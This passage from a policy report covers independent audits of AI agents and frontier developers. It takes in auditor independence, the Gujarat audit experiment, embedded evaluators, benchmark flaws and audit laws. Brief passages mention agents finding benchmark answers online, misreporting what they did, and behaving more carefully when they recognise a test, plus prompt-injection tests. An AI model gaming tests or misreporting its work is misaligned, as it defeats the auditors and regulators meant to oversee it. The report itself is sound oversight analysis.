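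| Forty hospitals jointly hire a firm | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals |

The firm in the last row is independent of the provider but not of the hospitals. It could therefore audit the agent's scaffold, but it shouldn't judge whether the hospitals set their payment limits properly.

METR's position at Anthropic resembles the third row. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fees, though it may still need developers to give it access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. But Anthropic chose METR, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

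Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, but the payment arrangement is a weakness. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the manager responsible for that client may have more to lose.

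A law shouldn't rely on the word "third-party" to settle these questions. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, so it could cover another department of the same company.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these questions comes from environmental audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit each year, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when the regulator changed that arrangement.

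The old system already had rules meant to keep auditors competent and independent. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile factory, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

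The study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each factory had to use.
- **Central payment:** auditors received their money from a common pool and not from the factory.
- **Fixed fee:** the fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
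- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited this class of factory themselves.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only:** the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

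Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a result passes without looking suspiciously good. The back-checks found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

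Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

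Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits gave a factory little reason to clean up unless it expected a serious penalty.

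Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests the payments helped. The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

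### What carries over to AI

Back-checks and penalties deter false reports more effectively when a regulator also assigns auditors to clients. Suppose a false report lets an auditor keep a client worth €1 million in future fees, and a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the falsehood. The penalty would have to exceed €5 million (€1 million ÷ 0.2) to make honesty the better choice. If a regulator assigns the auditor's next client, the false report no longer protects those fees, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the company offers a bribe.

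| Feature | Audit of the invoice agent | Audit of a frontier model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Practical once dozens of firms can do the work | Difficult, because only a few teams may be qualified |
| Central payment | Practical | Practical |
| Fixed fee | Practical for standard tests | Difficult, because the auditor may discover the need for more work |
| Back-checks | A second auditor repeats the tests on a saved copy of the agent | A second auditor can repeat tests, but can't observe a past decision as it happened |
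| Pay for accuracy | Possible if the regulator plants faults | Risky, because many conclusions are judgements with no known right answer |

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and auditors needed little time to learn about a new factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as in finance. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers, and a regulator could, for example, choose a qualified team at random every three years.

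Back-checks also need more care with AI. A second pollution reading taken ten days later still measures the same factory, but a second test of an agent may not measure the same system, because the provider may have changed its model by then. Even an unchanged agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single different result isn't evidence of a false report. The back-checker has to run the saved version of the agent many times and compare failure rates.

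Regulators could copy one of the study's methods at almost no cost by checking whether auditors of payment agents keep reporting failure rates just below the permitted maximum. That pattern would be a reason to order back-checks.

An AI regulator could run an experiment like the one on pollution audits in Gujarat. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Gujarat regulator took part from the start, approving the changes to the audit system and joining the study team. An AI regulator could assign auditors to a random half of the agents that need an audit, let providers choose their own auditors for the rest, and secretly recheck the audits in both groups.

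### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company, directly | Simple, and the company bears the cost of its own risk | The auditor has a reason to please it |
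| All companies, through a levy | No company's payment depends on its report | Someone has to set the levy and manage the pool |
| The government | No dependence on the industry | Budget cuts can weaken audits |
| Customers or insurers | They want to know about faults that could cost them money | They may ignore harm to other people |
| Donors | Possible before any law exists | Donors may lose interest or have ties to the industry |

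A levy is closest to what worked in Gujarat. The 40 hospitals in the earlier example pay €4.8 billion a year through the invoice agent. A levy of 0.01% on these payments would raise €480,000 a year, or €12,000 from each hospital on average, and would grow with the money at risk. The hospitals would pay it, which is fairer than charging a ten-person provider almost a quarter of its revenue.

Central payment won't help much if companies still choose their auditors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework proposing that large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Taken literally, this is contradictory because a fee is a financial tie. The framework also includes a better idea, a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

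### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The essay cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

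*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who sees the same material as Anthropic's staff can notice omissions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic by October. A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, and listed this requirement separately from testing and auditing.

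Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". They then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This objection goes beyond the four questions, because even an auditor whom a regulator chooses and pays can become friends with the company's staff.

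Gyges adds that the ties already exist. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a broader concern about letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow.

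One reply to the concern about capture is that METR has contradicted Anthropic, its host. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures in the private version of the report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This shows that METR is willing to correct Anthropic in public, but it is weak evidence against capture, because an auditor could dispute a number and still be too trusting about something more important.

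Auditors who visit once a year have less contact with staff than a resident team does, and can easily miss warnings like those before the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators can keep auditors close to the company while limiting the risk to their independence. The resident team could gather evidence, and colleagues who have never worked at the company could write the conclusions. If two of six residents left every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months. Departing evaluators should overlap with their replacements so that less knowledge of the company is lost.

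Another remedy would be a law that gives embedded evaluators their access and allows only a regulator to end it. They would then be in a similar position to a government bank supervisor, whom a bank can't send away after a critical report. For now, Anthropic's arrangement is a useful source of information, but it can't replace an audit that the company has no power to stop.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

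Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

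Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no further details. He said that talking to METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

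Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says the three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were previously normal. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, and disclosing something to an outside evaluator isn't always acceptable just because the evaluator means well. But employees who can't tell which disclosures are safe will probably say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

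An audit rule can reduce this uncertainty whichever account is true. It could list what employees may tell the auditor without asking permission, and require the auditor to keep that information confidential. Before a company could punish someone for speaking to the auditor, a neutral person could decide whether the disclosure fell within the audit's scope. The auditor should also record how many employees decline interviews, since a sudden rise after a dismissal would be a warning sign.

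### What auditors need to know

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. An audit of the invoice agent would therefore need experts in language models, software security, payments and hospital administration, and few firms employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia, in which one firm might test the model while another examines the accounts.

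AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can work under these conditions and still design a poor test, so AEF-1 is more useful for checking how an evaluation is set up than for proving the evaluator's competence.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems (a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI). It adds AI-specific requirements, including some for auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. A certifier that meets these requirements should be able to judge whether an agent provider has a sound procedure for testing updates, but it may not be able to find a prompt injection that diverts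 a payment.

Accreditation adds another check, in which a recognised body examines the auditor. Kim and colleagues describe training and accreditation for AI auditors as still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. An auditor could then be endorsed to audit payment agents without claiming expertise in biological weapons.

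Accreditors should test auditors' skill directly as well as check their qualifications, since Gujarat's dishonest auditors were qualified. They could give every applicant the same agent with 100 planted faults. An auditor who found 60 would probably find between 50% and 70% of similar faults in other agents. Accreditors would need new faults each time they ran the test, because applicants would soon learn the old ones.

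### Too few auditors

Suppose a country has 2,000 agents that move large sums, and each audit takes one auditor 60 working days. If an auditor works 200 days a year, the country needs 600 auditors to audit them all in a year. With only 150, it could audit 500 agents a year, so it would make sense to start with those that could do the most damage.

Independence rules can worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. Suppose only 20 people can audit the training of a frontier model, and 12 of them recently worked for four developers, three at each. Barring all 12 from every audit would leave eight people. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would leave 17 for each developer. The narrower rule is better while experts are scarce, although auditors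 who used to work for one developer may also go easy on a rival that could hire them next.

Loosening the competence requirements would be a worse response. An incompetent auditor can give a dangerous agent a favourable report even without a conflict of interest, and the hospital would have no way to tell that the report was wrong.

### A public body to oversee auditors

Finance has a model for supervising auditors. Duflo and colleagues explain that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. The Act also restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also supported mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt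 it.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They hope this would combine public authority with the private sector's speed.

The Gujarat results suggest that the body should have more power than the financial body it is modeled on, and should also assign auditors, manage the fee pool and order back-checks. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but that threat had little effect without regular checks on the auditors' work.

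Concentrating these powers in one body creates a risk, because companies would need to influence only that organisation. The body should therefore publish how it assigns auditors and how often back-checks contradict their findings. Its staff should face the same cooling-off periods as the auditors, and it should rotate who carries out the back-checks to make collusion harder.

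## Making audits comparable

A back-check can expose a careless auditor only if both auditors measured the same thing. A hospital choosing between two invoice agents also needs comparable audits. If one agent failed 2% of its tests and the other 5%, the second may be less safe, or its auditor may have used harder invoices.

### Three comparisons

Buyers want to compare two agents at the same stage, such as two invoice agents about to go on sale. Regulators want to compare one agent across stages, for example its results at release with its payments six months later. A body that supervises auditors has to compare two auditors' findings on the same agent. The table shows what to hold fixed in each comparison.

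| | Two agents, one stage | One agent, two stages | Two auditors, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and scaffold | Differ, so record both | Same, or record every change | The same saved copy |
| Tools and permissions | Equal powers, such as a €5,000 limit | Same, or record every change | Same |
| Tasks | The same invoices | A shared set, plus real payments later | The same invoices |
| Elicitation | Equal effort against each agent | Same | Same |
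| Computing budget | The same limit on time or money | The limit used in the hospital | Same |
| Grading and definition of failure | Same | Same | The same written definition, applied separately |

The first column assumes that the hospital buys finished products, so the scaffold is part of what it compares. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of scaffolds on medical tasks, compares them in a similar way. It keeps the tasks, model version, deadline and random seeds the same, but lets each scaffold use its own prompts and retry rules. A provider choosing a new model for an existing scaffold would keep the scaffold the same instead.

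Giving equally skilled attackers ten days with each agent would be a fairer way to equalize elicitation than sending both agents the same 100 attacks. If testers developed those attacks against the first agent, the second would have an advantage.

The last column describes only a check on the first auditor's accuracy. Searching for faults that the first auditor missed calls for different tests.

### Scaffolds, effort and unannounced changes

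For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. A specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a coding benchmark. In web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

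In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason more left its accuracy unchanged or lower, so an auditor can't rely on the highest reasoning setting to show the most an agent can do. One combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so it isn't clear which caused the ninefold gap in cost.

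Later studies disagree about whether scaffolds change the ranking of models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT in one scaffold but lost in three others, by up to 30 percentage points. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in all three scaffold settings, and the scaffold mainly affected how much results varied between runs. An auditor can't tell in advance which pattern will apply, so the scaffold has to be fixed or at least disclosed.

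*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that companies' own scores consistently exceed the best results with open-source scaffolds. It attributes an advantage of 2–4% for Claude and Gemini models to choices about the scaffold. A regulator therefore shouldn't compare a provider's own figure for one agent with an auditor's figure for another.

A model's name may not identify the version an auditor tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model's weights without notice while customers keep using the same address. A provider should therefore give the auditor either a fingerprint of the weights or a verifiable promise that a dated version won't change.

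### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Two auditors can run the same test, get the same score and both be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such errors. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
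- **Outcome validity:** a passing score means that the agent really completed the task.
- **Reporting:** the benchmark's makers disclose its weaknesses and the uncertainty in its results.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had reporting problems.

In one benchmark, agents handle requests from airline customers, and 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. A test containing only forged invoices would have the same flaw, because an agent that never paid anyone would get a perfect score.

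Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relies on websites that changed after its tests were written. The changes broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. It had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command hadn't run. Correcting this and another fault removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. That error is larger than most of the differences between scaffolds, so auditors should check a test before using it to compare agents.

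### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, has tried running the same agent tests in several countries. The European Commission announced the first results in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The main aim was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

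In the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on two benchmarks of 40 and 79 hacking tasks. They ran each task ten times and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model solved about 68% of tasks on one benchmark and about 10% on the other. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect, and doubling the computing budget hardly helped. More randomness in the answers lowered the success rate of only one model.

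Removing a tool also had no significant effect, but the agents could usually reach the same software another way, so an auditor can't conclude that tools are unimportant. An invoice agent without a payment tool, for example, may have no other way to reach the bank.

Faults in the test environment made the comparison between the two models less fair. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. One task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

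The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. In 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, AI graders disagreed with people about whether an agent had passed. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders counted it as a pass. A written definition of a pass could have settled such cases before the test.

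*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether two auditors would agree. The Singapore and South Korean institutes tested the same three models on 12 shared scenarios, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees. They agreed on the criteria and used the same AI grader, but each built its own test system. The table shows how often each model met every criterion for doing the task correctly in the six scenarios Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute.

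| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B came first in Singapore and last in South Korea. Most of the gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance, so neither ranking is reliable. But model B's score was 23 percentage points lower in South Korea, which is hard to explain by chance. The difference probably came from the test systems, which gave the agents different tools and different ways to talk to the simulated user.

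The safety results were much more consistent. Model B handled data safely in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's, while neither of the other models exceeded 57% at either institute. Different auditors can therefore agree on a large difference between agents even when they disagree on small ones.

The treatment of unfinished runs also affected the scores. On the scenarios that South Korea designed, eight of model C's 60 runs in Singapore hit a limit on the number of steps, and the institutes excluded them. Model C was fully correct in 65% of the remaining runs, but counting the unfinished runs as failures would lower the figure to 57%. South Korea used a different limit, and none of its runs reached it.

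### Is one agent really safer?

Suppose that an auditor tests two invoice agents 200 times each. Agent A fails 8 times (4%) and agent B fails 16 times (8%). Agent B seems to be twice as dangerous, but chance could explain the gap. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 4-point difference, from about −0.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor hasn't established that agent A is safer. If the true failure rates are 4% and 8%, the auditor would need about 550 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

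Giving both agents the same 200 invoices can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose both agents fail on seven invoices, only A fails on one, and only B fails on nine. The totals are still 8 and 16, but the auditor can now ignore the invoices on which the agents did equally well. A did better on nine of the remaining ten. The 95% interval for the difference narrows to roughly 1 to 7 percentage points, so A is probably safer on invoices of this kind. Readers can't do this calculation from the totals alone, so auditors should publish the result for each task, or give it to the regulator if the tasks are secret.

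The count also treats all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web-browsing benchmarks give a score of zero to both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. If agent A's eight failures were diverted payments and agent B's 16 were unnecessary questions to clerks, the hospital should prefer B.

### A common audit report

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report cover the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. These headings would help a reader find the main points, but a second auditor would need more detail to repeat the work. The table lists suggested fields for a common report, with entries from an imaginary release audit of the invoice agent.

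| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version 3.2, with fingerprints of the model and scaffold, a list of tools, a €5,000 limit and an empty memory |
| Audit | Release; assurance level 1; no access to training data |
| Tasks | 600 genuine invoices and 200 with hidden instructions, in two languages |
| Elicitation | Three experienced attackers for ten days each, with AI help |
| Budget | One attempt per invoice, with a limit of five minutes |
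| Definition of failure | Severe: money goes to the wrong account. Moderate: the amount is wrong. Minor: a valid invoice is still unpaid after two days |
| Unfinished runs | Counted as failures |
| Grading | A program compares the ledgers; two people check 10% of the runs and report how often they disagree with it |
| Results | Wrong amounts on 6 of 600 genuine invoices (1%; 95% interval 0.4% to 2.2%), with a result for each invoice |
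| Faults in the test | Four runs repeated after the simulated bank crashed |
| Conditions | The finding lapses if the model changes or the agent gains a tool |
| Prediction | Between 0.4% and 2.2% of ordinary payments in the hospital will have the wrong amount |
| Stored evidence | Logs, grading program and a saved copy of the agent |

The entry on AI help matters because such help can change the result considerably. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people attack a shopping agent with and without AI assistants. On average, 4.0% of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. Four specialists who act on audit findings also told the researchers in interviews that they wanted to know what an audit had covered, how the auditors had reached each finding, and whether an attack would still work after a repair.

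Stored evidence lets someone check the score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking recorded scores against the saved steps of a run, the grading code and repeated runs. This can show that an agent passed but misreported what it had done, or that the benchmark's own grading code doesn't reproduce a pass.

The public version should give only the number of successful attacks of each type, because attackers could reuse the invoices that fooled the agent. The next auditor should receive the attacks themselves.

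### Turning a release finding into a prediction

The operation audit can check the report's prediction by counting errors. If between 0.4% and 2.2% of the invoice agent's payments have the wrong amount, a hospital that makes 5,000 payments a month should see roughly 20 to 110 such errors a month. An auditor who reads a random sample of 500 payments should find about 2 to 11, with some variation due to chance.

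Suppose the auditor finds 20. Even if the true rate were at the top of the predicted range, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding so many. The auditor can look for the cause by repeating the release tests on both the saved copy and the version that the hospital now uses:

- If the current version now fails 4% of the old tests and the saved copy still fails 1%, the agent has become worse.
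- If both still fail about 1%, the old tests don't represent the hospital's work. Its invoices may be harder, its settings may differ, or the agent may behave more carefully when it recognises a test.

The release auditor should make separate predictions for ordinary invoices and attacks, since attacks are much rarer in the hospital than in the test. The auditor should also submit the predictions before the hospital starts using the agent, because it is easy to claim afterwards that everyone expected a bad result.

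Over time, a regulator could compare auditors by the accuracy of their predictions. If the agents one firm audits repeatedly make more errors in hospitals than the firm predicted, the regulator has a reason to check the firm's tests, even if no single report contains an obvious mistake.

### Fixed tests or changing ones?

If every auditor uses the same tests each year, the results are easy to compare, but providers can prepare for the tests. A provider might train its agent on the test invoices, either deliberately or because someone posted them online. Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases in which agents themselves found a benchmark's answers online. They also discovered that one published scaffold for the airline benchmark included real test questions among its examples.

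New tests are harder to prepare for, but they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, switching benchmarks changed the results far more than switching models did. If an agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 20% on new tests, the agent may have become worse or the new tests may be harder.

Combining public and secret tasks would reduce both problems. Suppose auditors use a public core of 200 tasks and a secret set of another 200, and replace a quarter of the secret tasks every three months. They also keep copies of several older agents and run them on each new set. If an agent's failure rate doubles on a new set and the older agents' rate does too, the new tasks are probably harder. If an agent fails 2% of the core tasks and 20% of the secret ones, while the older agents do about equally well on both, its developers may have trained it on the core.

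Secret tasks stay secret only if auditors run them on a computer that the provider can't monitor. Where auditors can't do this, they should treat each task as public once the provider's agent has received it, so they need a constant supply of new tasks.

Providers could fairly object that they can't check secret tasks for mistakes, which are likely given the flaws in most of the ten published benchmarks. Before using a task, the auditors could have a person solve it and confirm that an agent fails if it does nothing. They could also use a tool like BenchJack, which *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes as an AI agent that looks for ways to get a high score without solving any tasks. Publishing tasks after they leave the secret set would let providers challenge past results.

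This mixture is a better basis for mandatory audits than either fixed or entirely new tests. Auditors should still spend part of their time on attacks designed for each agent, and report those results separately because they aren't suitable for ranking agents.

### Do risk taxonomies help?

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of things that can go wrong. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 such taxonomies for AI and argue that this variety makes it hard for regulators to compare audits. One auditor may report a "privacy leak" and another "sensitive data disclosure" without anyone knowing whether they mean the same fault.

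Comparable audits need more than shared names. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, show the remaining steps with published results for an old version of GPT-4. The test measured how often the model revealed an email address from earlier in its input. It never did so when simply asked, but did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a leak and 84% after seeing three. Under the firm's thresholds, these results have severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst score determines the grade, which is an E. Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden that the model's protection worked only against the simplest request.

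Another firm could use the same name, run the same test and still award a better grade by setting its thresholds higher. Eticas has published its list of established risks but only one full example of its thresholds, so outsiders can't reproduce most of its grades. For compulsory audits, a regulator should publish the definition of each failure and the thresholds for each grade, and keep only the test tasks secret. It could begin with a few serious failures, such as diverted payments, without first agreeing on a complete list of AI risks.

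### Technical standards for agent tests

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments, with deadlines in March and April, and planned to hold meetings from April about obstacles in particular industries.

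NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency will produce voluntary guidelines and develop security evaluations that could inform "consumer comparison". These evaluations could help a hospital choose between agents. But the initiative's initial plans don't define a failed run or set a format for audit reports, and voluntary guidelines can't require providers to use the same test.

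The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that it offers limited guidance on turning such terms into measurable criteria. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write supporting standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The standards are meant to cover high-risk AI in general, so a finished standard on accuracy might still not specify how many times to run an agent or how to count unfinished runs.

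International work on common agent tests has also been slow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise that the network of institutes had published after the one in July 2025, and the United States didn't take part in that one. Singapore and South Korea's test was a separate project.

A regulator could require a common report format before any of these bodies agree on common tests. At first, auditors would fill in the same fields with results from different tasks, so many of the numbers wouldn't be comparable. But readers could see why the numbers differed, and the standards bodies would learn which differences most need a common rule.

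## Laws and bills that require audits

A common report format is useful only if someone has to commission an audit. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The table lists laws and proposals separately, as of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
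| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Annual |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply; most high-risk rules start in December 2027 | For a few kinds of product; outside tests of the most capable models under a voluntary code |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Annual, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
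| ASSURE Act | California bill | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |

The laws also differ in the standard auditors apply. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks the company mainly against its own safety plan. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor also judges whether the plan is good enough. For example, if a developer promises to test each model against 50 hidden instructions, a compliance auditor would confirm that it ran the tests, while an adequacy assessor could object that 50 are too few.

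### Illinois: an annual audit of the company's plan

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the topics the framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the companies' own use of their models. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model.

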